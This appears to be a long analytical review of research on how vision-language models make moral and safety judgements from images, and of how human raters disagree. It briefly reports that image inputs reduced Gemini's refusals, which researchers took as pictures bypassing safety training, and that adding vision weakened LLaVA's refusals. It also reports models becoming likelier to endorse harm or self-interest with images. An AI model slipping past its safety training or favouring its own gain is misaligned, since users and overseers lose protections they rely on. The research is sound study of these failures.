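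In dilemmas that set one moral foundation against another, the models gave fairly balanced weight to all five foundations when given text. Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-4o-mini shifted towards care and loyalty with captions, before they had to answer from the image itself. LLaVA shifted the same way, most strongly with images, when it largely stopped favouring authority and purity. Llama's preferences weakened across all five foundations.

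The models also became more likely to use harm as a means and to act in their own interest. The table shows each factor's effect in log odds. A positive number means the factor makes "yes" more likely.

| Model | Factor | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | Harm is a means to the goal | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Harm is a means to the goal | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
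| LLaVA 1.6 34B | The decision-maker benefits | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

For LLaVA, a personal benefit multiplied the odds of acting by about 0.84 with text and 1.58 with images.

With text, the models preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men, and the poor over the rich. Captions weakened these preferences, and images brought almost all of them close to zero. Yang and colleagues call this a degradation, which seems fair when a model no longer favours humans over animals. But a model that stops favouring women over men has arguably become more impartial, and people disagree about whether age should count. The experiment shows that the models are inconsistent, but it had no human participants, so it often can't show which of their answers is better.

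In a larger set of trolley problems, the researchers varied the number of people together with their race, gender and profession. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the number of lives accounted for about 22 per cent of the influence on its decisions with captions and under 5 per cent with images, while the share for the characters' attributes rose from 58 to 95 per cent. This appears to contradict the finding that preferences between groups vanished. Yang and colleagues explain that the models respond to combinations of attributes instead of to each one separately. The percentages must also add up to 100, so the share for attributes could grow simply because the other influences shrank.

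Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main exception. When the dilemmas came as images, it remained sensitive to the number of lives and its response to personal benefit barely changed, although it favoured its own gain more than the other models did in all three conditions. It also refused fewer dilemmas as images, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that pictures bypass safety training. However, its refusal rate on the trolley set fell only from 0.55 to 0.06 per cent, and the researchers had turned off the adjustable safety filters. Such a small drop can't explain the large changes in the other models.

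### Did the models simply fail to read the scene?

The caption condition is meant to answer this objection. If a model can describe the scene, copy out the words and then answer much as it does with text, it could extract the facts from the picture. This argument is fairly strong for the dilemmas about numbers of lives, because every model's transcriptions matched the printed words by at least 95 per cent and most models' answers with captions resembled their answers with text.

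The evidence that the models could read the images is weaker for the trolley set. Yang and colleagues state that all six models scored above 95 per cent on transcription, but their appendix gives 84 per cent for Llama and 67 per cent for GPT-4o-mini on these problems. These figures include refusals to transcribe as failures. When a model refused, the researchers gave it the correct text, so in those cases the caption condition can't show that the model had read the image. A high match score can also hide a serious mistake, since replacing "six" with "three" in a long paragraph barely lowers it.

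Even a model that can transcribe the paragraph perfectly when asked may fail to use it when deciding. In the caption condition, the model gets separate instructions to describe the picture and read the text before it decides, while in the image condition it has to do everything at once and answer in one word. Wealth and education offer a useful check because the model can learn about them only from the printed words. If preferences about wealth weaken along with the others, poor use of those words is a likelier cause than the characters' appearance.

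Two more conditions would help settle the question, one with the paragraph printed on a blank background and one with the drawing accompanied by the dilemma as ordinary text. If the blank background flattened the answers just as much, the problem would be in reading words from an image, not in moral judgement. The experiment so far makes a general inability to read the scene unlikely, at least for the dilemmas about numbers, but it doesn't rule out a failure to use the scene when deciding.

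### Stronger models can do better with pictures

*MM-MoralBench*, formerly M3oralBench, found that some models do better with pictures than with written descriptions. It presents 1,160 scenarios as generated pictures with speech bubbles. Models judge whether the behaviour is wrong, name the moral foundation it violates, and choose between two responses. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-5 scored 77 per cent with pictures and 73 per cent with descriptions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71 and 68 per cent. An older model, mPLUG-Owl2, scored 48 per cent with pictures but 68 per cent with descriptions.

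*MM-MoralBench* attributes an error to perception if the model gets the written version of a scenario right, and to moral reasoning if it gets both the written and pictured versions wrong. Larger and newer models in the same family made fewer perceptual errors, but their moral errors hardly decreased. The judgement task, however, pairs each morally wrong scenario with an acceptable one that has the same picture but different words in the speech bubble. The picture alone therefore can't show which scenario is wrong, so the task mostly tests whether a model can judge a remark in its setting.

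In *Moralise*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested visual evidence more directly. Their benchmark contains 2,481 pairs of real images and texts, collected from sites such as Pinterest and Reddit, and covers 13 moral topics, including harm, fairness, liberty and respect. They labelled each violation to show whether the image or the text conveys it. They asked 19 models first to judge whether each scenario was morally wrong, then to identify the topic.

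| Task | Proprietary models, average | Open models, average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the scenario is wrong | 88.3% | 83.6% | Gemma 3 27B, 89.6% |
| Name one violated topic | 66.6% | 42.6% | o4-mini, 72.8% |

The models often reached the correct verdict without identifying the right reason. Qwen2.5-VL 7B judged 89 per cent of scenarios correctly but named the right topic in only 31 per cent. A high score on one topic can also be misleading. LLaVA 7B identified 97 per cent of the justice violations but averaged 16 per cent across all topics, which suggests that it answered "justice" by default. In every task, the models' scores were higher and varied less when the text conveyed the violation. According to the summary published with *MORALISE* at ICML 2026, models had particular trouble naming the violated concern when the evidence was visual.

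These scores may already be out of date, because the newest models in the four benchmarks, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, came out in 2025. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the moral verdicts of newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a reasoning step, but it does not study images. In *MM-MoralBench*, reasoning before answering clearly raised one of three models' scores, barely changed another's, and slightly lowered the third's.

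### One correct verdict per picture

In one *MM-MoralBench* picture, a man on a train says "I'll take this seat next to her." The reference answer is "not morally wrong". Qwen3-VL 8B gave the same answer, but the version that reasons first called the behaviour wrong, on the grounds that the man might be treating the woman as an object. *MM-MoralBench* describes this as overthinking. Some people would probably suspect the same of the man, but the benchmark has no votes to show how many.

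*MM-MoralBench* adapted the scenarios meant to show wrongdoing from short written stories that people had judged in an earlier survey, which gives some evidence of how people divide. On average, 82 per cent of respondents called the breaches of loyalty wrong, yet the benchmark counts "not wrong" as an error. It also puts each question to a model five times and keeps only the most common answer. A model that answered "wrong" four times out of five would come close to the human split on loyalty, but it would get the same score as a model that always answered "wrong".

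Lin and colleagues' judgement task has a similar problem. They take their categories from Turiel's domain theory, which separates moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as ignoring a dress code. But their models can answer only "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong". Someone who considers a breach of etiquette merely bad manners would answer "not morally wrong" and might be marked wrong.

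| Benchmark | Pictures | Standard for the model's answer | Treatment of human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormLens, by Han and colleagues | Photographs | Raters' verdicts | Any rater's verdict accepted; three-way splits left out |
| Moral Dilemma Simulation, by Yang and colleagues | Game-style drawings | The model's own answers to text | No human judgements |
| Moralise, by Lin and colleagues | Real images from websites | Labels chosen by graduate students | Majority vote |
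| *MM-MoralBench* | Generated scenes with speech bubbles | One reference answer | Not recorded |

A model could get full marks on Moralise and MM-MoralBench by always giving the expected verdict, without accounting for the possibility that people disagree. NormLens has the votes needed to test whether a model accounts for it, but Han and colleagues left modelling disagreement between raters to future work.

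## Who disagrees about images, and how much of it do group differences explain?

NormLens has at most five votes per picture, too few to show which kinds of people disagree. Rastogi and colleagues at Google DeepMind built DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a dataset of generated images with about 32 ratings per picture and each rater's gender, age and ethnicity. Women found the pictures more harmful than men did, and Black raters found them more harmful than White raters did, but most of the disagreement is among people in the same group. The raters judged harm instead of morality, and the study did not train a model.

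### How DIVE chose its pictures and raters

The pictures come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmless-sounding prompts that lead text-to-image models to produce unsafe pictures. The submitter called each prompt-picture pair unsafe, and five policy raters, who are trained in safety guidelines, then judged it. Rastogi and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs, of which 450 involve bias, 300 sexually explicit content and 250 violence. When a topic had more pairs than they needed, they first took those on which these six people were most evenly split.

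DIVE is good for studying disagreement but poor for measuring how common it is, because its pictures were chosen partly for having already divided people. About 17 per cent of pairs in the original collection had between two and four "unsafe" judgements out of six, compared with 53 per cent in DIVE. Raters would presumably agree more about ordinary pictures than the 0.24 found for DIVE. The instructions also told raters to draw on their own values and experiences.

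The 637 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and each rated about 50 pairs. Their 30 groups combine two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. All of them lived in the United States or Britain, so DIVE can't show how their ratings would differ from those of people in other countries, such as China. They had also agreed to see harmful content, so the people who find such pictures most upsetting probably didn't take part. Some ethnic categories are very broad. "East Asian" includes Middle Eastern raters, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asian ones.

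For each pair, raters scored on a five-point scale how harmful or offensive they found the image and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it. They could also answer "unsure", name the type of harm, and leave a comment.

### How far apart are the groups?

| Comparison | Probability that the first group rates higher, harm to oneself | The same, harm to others | Mean harm to oneself, from 0 to 4 |
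|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.08 and 0.85 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.20 and 0.77 |
| Gen Z (18–27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.97 and 0.96 |

A probability of 0.5 means that neither group tends to give higher ratings. If ties count as half, as in the standard form of this test, 0.55 means that a random woman's rating is higher than a random man's 10 percentage points more often than it is lower. The difference is 14 points between Black and White raters and 0.6 points between the youngest and oldest generations.

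Rastogi and colleagues conclude that demographics are "a crucial proxy" for different viewpoints. The differences are statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 ratings even a negligible difference can be significant, as the result for age shows. Ratings from the same person also aren't independent, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed DIVE with a model that deals with this problem. Two of the three had worked on the original dataset. Their starting point is

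H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here H_ij is the rating that rater i gave to pair j, and β₀ is the overall average. The term u_i is how severe rater i generally is, v_j is how harmful pair j generally seems, and ε_ij is the remainder. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to the model reduced the variance of u_i by 8.9 per cent. The typical spread between raters is the square root of that variance, so it shrank by less than 5 per cent. The model did fit significantly better, so the groups do differ, but over nine-tenths of the variance in people's general severity has some other source.

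In DIVE, sorting raters into cultural zones by their country of birth added nothing once the model included demographics. It did add something in six of the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues studied. DIVE was an exception, possibly because its raters were born in 50 countries but lived in only two.

This analysis could underestimate the groups' influence, because it gives each group one fixed shift for every picture. If a group objects more than other raters to some pictures and less to others, the differences can cancel out. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study of the comments that DIVE's raters left, describes a pair involving a racial slur. Every Black rater judged the image safe and every other rater judged it unsafe, a reversal of the usual direction that a fixed shift can't represent.

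### Agreement within a group

The group association index captures some of what a fixed shift misses. It divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and others

A value above 1 means group members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues computed this value for single attributes and for pairs of attributes, using the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

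| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black, Gen Z | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, Millennial | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| South Asian women | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| Latinx, Gen X | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| East Asian, Gen X | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Rastogi and colleagues argue that narrower groups are more cohesive than broad ones. That is true of younger Black raters, but raters in the last two groups in the table agree with outsiders more than with members of their own group. The researchers calculated 41 values, and only the first three in the table remain significant after a correction for running so many tests.

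Young Black raters are the most cohesive group, but even their agreement is low, at 0.33, so a single answer on their behalf would hide most of their disagreement.

### Would a different panel flag different pictures?

Companies often have only three to five people check a picture, so a modest difference between groups could change the outcome. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by drawing five ratings of each pair from one group and five from everyone else, then checking whether each average crossed the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated the draw 100 times and kept the pairs for which only the group's average crossed the threshold in at least half of the draws.

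South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs, about 6 per cent of the 450, that the rest of the pool passed. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. For each harm type, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men passed. These numbers are small, but they would matter to a company that wants to find stereotypes before its users do.

These results are also less reliable than the 100 repetitions might suggest, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per pair, so repeated draws of five mostly reuse the same ratings. The simulation doesn't show that six other people from the same group would flag the same pictures.

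Saakyan and colleagues looked for a similar effect by culture. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether people's values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. In DIVE, 123 of the 887 usable pairs, about 14 per cent, would probably seem unsafe to a majority in exactly one quadrant. But their criteria were generous, since any rating above zero counted as "unsafe" and three ratings were enough to represent a quadrant. Across their datasets, the share fell from roughly 10 per cent to 3 per cent when they required a higher probability.

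### Trained reviewers and automatic filters

Rastogi and colleagues also compared DIVE's raters with the policy raters and with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters rated 24 per cent of the pairs unsafe, ShieldGemma 25 per cent and LlavaGuard 34 per cent. Of the 450 bias pairs, 307 were rated safe by all three and only 16 were rated unsafe by all three. All three missed many cases of bias that DIVE's raters had flagged. The policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent pictures, and ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones.

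The way pairs were selected for DIVE makes the policy raters look more lenient than they were. Most of them had called about 53 per cent of the pairs in the original collection unsafe, compared with 24 per cent of those in DIVE. The selection favoured pairs on which they had split and left out nearly all of the 2,308 that everyone had called unsafe. Because the comparison uses hard cases, it doesn't give their normal error rate.

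The scores used to judge classifiers also discard disagreement among raters. Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, then used the most common value for each pair. On average, about 15 raters shared that value, and roughly half had given a different one. A classifier could therefore be counted as missing a harm that half the raters didn't see either.

The result for bias is still plausible, because recognising a stereotype often takes cultural knowledge that a written policy lacks. But Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they couldn't tell whether the difference came from the raters' training or backgrounds.

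### Which disagreements are moral?

Wang and colleagues analysed the 5,372 comments in DIVE and found several causes of disagreement that have little to do with values.

Some raters didn't understand what they were looking at and expressed confusion in 168 comments. Others read meaning into flaws in the images. One rater dismissed a distorted face as a harmless fault, while another took the distortion in a different picture as a sign of pain. If two people reacted in these different ways to the same picture, they would be disagreeing about what it shows, and a better image generator might remove the disagreement.

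Raters also interpreted the task differently. They were asked to judge the image, but some also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters selected violence as the reason for harm and four selected "not harmful". Several knew it was paint but judged the image as someone who hadn't read the prompt would see it, pointing out that the paint would look like blood.

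The question about harm to others is especially ambiguous because it doesn't specify who the others are. About 79 per cent of raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. The mean gap was 0.34 points among White raters and 0.14 among Black raters. Perhaps the two groups pictured different people, or predicted different reactions from the same people. The group association index and the comparison with classifiers both use the higher of the two scores, so they mix raters' own judgements with their guesses about other people's.

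Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o code the comments by moral foundation, and it found moral language in 24.4 per cent. Agreement on a pair was slightly lower when comments concerned care or purity, while the other foundations showed no clear link. This is weak evidence that part of the disagreement is moral, because GPT-4o's coding is unreliable. On a test set of Reddit posts, only 31 per cent of the posts it labelled as purity belonged in that category, and it found only 20 per cent of the posts that did. For care, the figures were 75 and 42 per cent. In one DIVE comment, it counted a mention of nudity as a purity concern, although a person can notice nudity without condemning it.

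Wang and colleagues also tested whether groups differ because they react to pictures of people like themselves. Women's scores for harm to themselves and to others were closer together than men's, and removing 350 sexual or gender-related pairs hardly changed this. The corresponding difference between White and non-White raters also remained after they removed pairs about race and nationality. So offence at how one's own group is portrayed doesn't explain these differences, though broader social experience still might.

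The comments can't show how much of the disagreement each cause accounts for. Raters commented on only 17 per cent of the ratings, and a third of raters never commented. Ninety raters left more than 20 comments each, and together they wrote at least a third of all comments.

### Telling a minority view from a mistake

Confusion and ambiguous questions are faults in the task, but raters can also be careless, and a developer who keeps every vote will keep the careless ones too. Rastogi and colleagues included five obviously harmless pairs in each session, such as an ordinary photo of an Irish dog, to check that raters were paying attention. They also flagged raters who worked very fast, contradicted themselves or hardly commented.

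One of Rastogi and colleagues' warning signs was a rater choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times in a session of about 55 pairs. This rule flags people who click the same button throughout, but also people who sincerely find little to object to. The team therefore had a person inspect flagged raters' answers before deciding whom to exclude. A reviewer can still reject a sincere minority view, as with NormLens.

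A more direct check would be to show raters some of the same pictures again a week later. If a rater calls a picture harmful both times, that is probably her settled view. If many raters change their answers, much of the disagreement is noise. DIVE has only one response per rater for each pair, so a careless slip and a strong personal reaction to one picture both end up in ε_ij in the equation above, and statistical analysis of the existing ratings can't fully separate them.

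### Does naming a group change a model's ratings?

If group membership strongly predicted people's judgements, a model might be able to rate pictures on a group's behalf. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They asked it to score each picture's harm from 0 to 4, either with no demographic information or from the perspective of one of the 30 groups. A third version of the prompt also included a few example ratings.

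They compared the model's scores with each group's ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau is 1 when two sets of scores rank the pictures in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

| Prompt | Women | Men | Black raters | White raters | Gen Z | Gen X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demographics | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
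| Demographics | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| Demographics and examples | 0.242 | 0.222 | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.225 |

The average correlation was higher when the prompt named a group, at about 0.23 compared with 0.024, but this may not reflect successful steering. The improvement is nearly the same for every group, and only the prompts that name a group explain that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe. Without that explanation, the model may have misread the scale, so the explanation alone could account for much of the gain. Testing a prompt that explains the scale without naming a group would show how much.

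Even then, a higher correlation wouldn't prove that the model had learned anything about a particular group. It might just have become better at judging which pictures most people find harmful. One could test this by asking the model to rate pictures as a young Black woman and comparing its scores with those of older White men. If its scores matched the men's as well as they matched young Black women's, the group label would not have made them any more specific to that group.

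Kendall's tau also can't detect one of the main differences in DIVE, which is that women gave higher harm ratings than men on average. Tau depends only on the order of a model's scores, so adding one point to all of them wouldn't change it. A model could therefore misjudge how harshly every group rates harm overall and still score well. Rastogi and colleagues themselves describe the improvement as small and inconsistent, and note that the model was small for its time.

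### Can demographics predict one person's judgement?

The best evidence on this question comes from text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The datasets contain about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The study trains a model on ratings from people who disagree, but it doesn't include images, and none of the five tasks involves making a direct moral judgment.

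The model received the text either alone or with the rater's demographic attributes (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both. In a test where the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, the demographic attributes improved its predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Using both was almost no better than using the ID number without the attributes.

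In the other test, the raters were not in the training data. As expected, the ID numbers didn't help, but the attributes barely helped either. If the model had learned how, for example, older women with college degrees tend to rate offensive comments, the attributes should have improved its predictions for new raters in that group.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why the attributes had helped in the first test. Most of the gain came from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her description works like an ID number, and the model can draw on her ratings of other texts. The attributes did not consistently help for raters who shared a profile with many others.

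Giving the model each rater's ID number helps preserve disagreement among known raters, but it doesn't help with new ones. On the most contested texts, the model with ID numbers came closest to the actual spread of ratings.

These results come only from American raters and almost entirely from one model. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which demographics worked better than ID numbers, so the ranking may depend on the dataset. DIVE would be a good dataset for repeating the experiment with images, because about 21 people share each combination of gender, age and ethnicity. A model couldn't identify an individual from those three attributes, and any gain for new raters would have to come from something the group has in common.

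"A crucial proxy" is therefore too strong as a claim about predicting what a given person thinks, but it is easier to defend as advice on whom to recruit. A panel with no Black raters would have unanimously called the picture involving the slur unsafe, and nobody would have known there was another view. Recruiting by demographics makes such views more likely to appear in the data, even though recruiters can't tell in advance who will hold them. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's own rating habits or moral values predicted their safety judgements better than demographics did. They still recommend recruiting by demographics and culture, partly because asking every rater about their values is expensive.

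## Do graded ratings and rankings capture more than a yes-or-no label?

Two people can agree that an action is acceptable and still disagree about how acceptable it is. A yes-or-no label hides that disagreement, and it also puts a generous act in the same class as one that merely does no harm. To avoid this, Park and colleagues built MM-SCALE, which uses ratings from 1 to 5. The first edition, from February 2026, has 32,212 actions and uses them to train vision-language models. A later edition has 21,977 actions and only tests models. Together the editions cover images, moral judgement and training, but both average their raters' answers, so their claim to represent plural views is weak.

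### Safe or unsafe, better or worse

Two earlier datasets show what the graded ratings were meant to improve on. Both concern safety rather than morality.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, a dataset that sorts images and instructions into safe and unsafe. Its training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 harmless ones. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, wrote one instruction for each harmful image, with an answer explaining the harm. For each harmless image, it wrote a safe and an unsafe instruction, with an answer to each. Zong and colleagues then fine-tuned models to reproduce these roughly 3,000 answers.

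More refusals were desirable because teaching a language model to handle images had weakened its earlier safety training, even when it received only text. In one test, the language model Vicuna 7B failed to refuse 9.5 per cent of the unsafe questions, while LLaVA 7B, the vision-language model built on it, failed to refuse 26.5 per cent. A yes-or-no label suits this problem because the model must either answer or refuse, but it works much less well for judging an action such as letting a former thief back into your house.

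For *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 12 vision-language models to questions about images. For each question, they paired two answers from groups that a safety classifier had rated differently, and used GPT-4V to choose the better one on harmlessness and helpfulness together. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, in case the order affected the choice. They used the resulting 100,788 examples to train LLaVA with DPO and with reinforcement learning.

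A preference pair records which answer is better but not whether either is good enough. The safety classifier rated 11.7 per cent of the preferred answers in the training set as unsafe, and it found nothing unsafe in more than half of the rejected ones. GPT-4V labelled both datasets, so they contain no disagreement between people for a model to learn.

Suppose people give three actions in the same picture average ratings of 5, 3 and 1. The table shows which information from these ratings each kind of training data would keep.

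| Label | What the model receives | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with the line at 2.5 | Acceptable, acceptable, unacceptable | That the first action is better than the second |
| Pairs | First over second, first over third, second over third | Whether any of the three is acceptable |
| Ranking | First, second, third | Whether any of the three is acceptable |
| Mean ratings | 5, 3, 1 | How the raters divided |

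### How Park and colleagues collected the ratings

Park and colleagues started with the Commonsense Norm Bank, which *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes as 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, all in text. They dropped the situations that a language model labelled impossible to picture, and turned the rest into images with the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion v1.5 and DALL·E 3.

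Each image comes with several actions. One set about theft consists of owning up and returning what was stolen, letting someone back in who has stolen from you before, and feeling guilty after stealing. Three raters from the United States or Britain scored how morally acceptable each action was in the scene. They also marked whether they based their answer on the text, the image or both. Because every action in a set is paired with the same picture, differences between their ratings can't be explained just by how pleasant the picture is.

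The raters used an interface called MORALE, in which a vision-language model predicts a score for each action. If the prediction is at least one point away from the rater's score, MORALE prompts the rater to confirm the score and the choice of text, image or both. If the two scores are close, it prompts the rater to suggest another action for the same picture. The model can't change a rating itself.

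In the later edition, raters went through the confirmation step for 24 per cent of the actions and changed their rating for 366 of them, or 1.7 per cent of the dataset. The direct pressure on raters looks small, but it probably falls more heavily on those with unusual views, who will disagree with the model more often and have to confirm more answers. The model also influences which actions enter the dataset, because raters suggest new ones only where it has roughly matched their ratings. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the collection with a different model to measure this effect.

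The choice of image generator may also affect the ratings. The share of actions at a given rating differed by up to 15.7 percentage points between the Stable Diffusion and DALL·E pictures. The two sets contain different scenes, so this difference doesn't prove that picture style changes moral judgement, but it is a reason to test whether it does.

### Did the pictures change 68 per cent of the judgements?

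The February edition reports that 68.1 per cent of judgements differed from the text-only label in the Norm Bank. The pictures may not account for all of these differences, because the raters and the rating scale had also changed. If the pictures did account for all of them, text-only moral data would be close to useless for training models on images.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* explains that the Norm Bank kept the original crowdworkers' judgements unchanged from several existing datasets, including ones on social norms, short moral stories and social bias. Park and colleagues recruited different people and had them use a five-point scale. Comparing a verdict such as "It's bad" with a mean rating of 2.67 requires a rule for which ratings match which verdicts, and a different rule would produce a different percentage agreement.

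The raters may have been answering different questions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi, the model trained on the Norm Bank, labelled drinking soy milk when you have a soy allergy as bad, though it is unwise rather than immoral. Someone asked how *morally* acceptable this is might reasonably answer 4, with or without a picture.

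In the February edition, about 82 per cent of judgements changed, whether raters attributed them to the text, the image or both. If the pictures had caused the changes, judgements attributed to the text alone should have changed much less often. This suggests that the change of raters and scale explains a large part of the difference. It is only a rough check, because people aren't always right about what influenced them, and it doesn't rule out an effect of the pictures.

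These figures are also hard to reconcile. Elsewhere the February edition reports that 1.36 of the 3.48 actions per image, or 39 per cent, diverged from the text-only label. The three percentages may count different things, but none of them measures the effect of seeing a picture. To measure that, researchers would need two comparable groups to rate the same actions on the same scale, one with the pictures and one without.

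### Learning from a whole ranking

The February edition trained its models with ListMLE, a loss that treats an entire ranking as one training example. Xia, Liu and colleagues developed it in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (2008) for tasks such as ordering search results.

Suppose that people have ranked n actions, and write s₁ for the model's score for the action they put first, s₂ for the one they put second, and so on. ListMLE imagines building the ranking by drawing actions one at a time. At each step, the chance of drawing an action is proportional to the exponential of its score, and an action that has been drawn leaves the pool. The probability of drawing them in the order that people chose is

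P(order) = ∏ᵢ [ exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) ]

where ∏ᵢ means multiplying the terms for every position i from 1 to n. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model. The loss is −log P(order), so it is small when the model's scores make the human ranking likely.

Take the three actions rated 5, 3 and 1, and suppose the model scores them 2, 1 and 0. The chance of drawing the best action first is

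e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67

Two actions remain, and the chance of drawing the better one is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73. The last draw is certain. The probability of the whole ranking is therefore about 0.49, and the loss is about 0.72. If the model had scored the actions 0, 1 and 2 instead, the chances for the first two draws would be 0.09 and 0.27, and the loss would rise to about 3.72.

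With only two actions, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so pairwise training is the smallest case of ListMLE. A longer list adds consistency because the model has to place all the actions on one scale at once.

Park and colleagues collected graded human ratings, but their training loss uses only the order of those ratings. Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 produce the same loss as ratings of 5, 4 and 3, although the second set contains no action that people found unacceptable.

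An older method, ListNet, turns the human ratings into probabilities and trains the model to match them. If two actions have ratings of 5 and 4, and ListNet uses these directly as scores, the target is a 73 per cent chance of ranking the first action above the second. A model that is 95 per cent sure has a higher loss than one that is 73 per cent sure, even though both have the order right. Xia and colleagues consider this a defect, and for search results they're probably right. For moral ratings it could be an advantage, since a model shouldn't become certain about a preference that people hold only weakly.

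### What training on rankings achieved

Park and colleagues trained four vision-language models on rankings, and compared the results with training on pairwise and binary labels. Their main measure was NDCG@5, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top five places. The calculation goes through the model's ranking from the top and adds up the human ratings, giving less weight to lower places. It then divides the total by the best total possible. In one common version the total is

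DCG = rel₁ / log₂(2) + rel₂ / log₂(3) + … + rel₅ / log₂(6)

where rel₁ is the human rating of the action that the model put first. For the ratings 5, 3 and 1, the correct order gives 5 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 7.39. The reverse order gives 1 + 1.89 + 2.5 = 5.39, so its NDCG is 5.39 / 7.39, or 0.73. A model that shuffled the three actions at random would average 0.86. Another common version replaces each rating r with 2^r − 1, which makes mistakes at the top more costly. In that version the reverse order scores 0.58 and random shuffling averages 0.77.

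For Qwen2-VL, one of the four models, NDCG@5 was 0.76 after training on binary labels, 0.86 after training on pairs and 0.89 after training on rankings. Most of the improvement (0.10 of 0.13) therefore came from learning comparisons of any kind, and going from pairs to whole rankings added only 0.03.

Even that small gain may not come from richer information. A ranking of three actions contains three pairs, so pairwise training is at a disadvantage unless it receives all three. NDCG@5 also favours the ranking method, ListMLE, because it measures how well models order actions, which is what ListMLE trains them to do. On a separate safety measure, the unsafe rate, pairwise training did slightly better than training on rankings. The February results are fairly good evidence that graded labels work better than binary ones, at least for ordering actions, but they don't show that rankings are clearly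 better than pairs.

### High scores without the right order

The later edition contains no training results. According to its checklist, Park and colleagues trained no models for it, and its conclusion mentions training methods only as future work. They tested six existing models, none of which they had trained on MM-SCALE. Each model saw an image and an action and had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 5.

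The later edition adds a stricter measure called within-image pairwise accuracy. It takes two actions in the same image whose mean human ratings differ by at least one point, and checks whether the model gives the higher rating to the action people preferred. A tie counts as half correct, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Model | NDCG@5 | Within-image accuracy | Within-image accuracy with step-by-step reasoning |
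|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.94 | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.94 | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.94 | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.95 | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 58% | 55% |

Every model looks excellent when measured by NDCG@5, but within-image accuracy ranges from 53 to 62 per cent across all the prompts that Park and colleagues tried. For the weakest results, the margin of error includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The margins are also too wide to rank the models. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy of 56 per cent could be anywhere from 49 to 62 per cent.

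The NDCG formula helps to explain the contrast. A model that ranks an action rated 3 above one rated 4 has the order wrong, but it still scores 0.94 under the version worked through above. Misordering actions with similar ratings lowers the score only slightly, and many ratings in MM-SCALE are close together, with 58 per cent of the means rounding to 4 or 5.

The untrained models' score of 0.94 isn't directly comparable with the trained Qwen2-VL's 0.89, because the two editions contain different actions and the February one left out those on which raters disagreed most. In either edition, a high NDCG@5 doesn't show that a model can order the actions in one picture. Nobody has yet reported whether training on MM-SCALE's rankings raises within-image accuracy, which is the result that would matter most.

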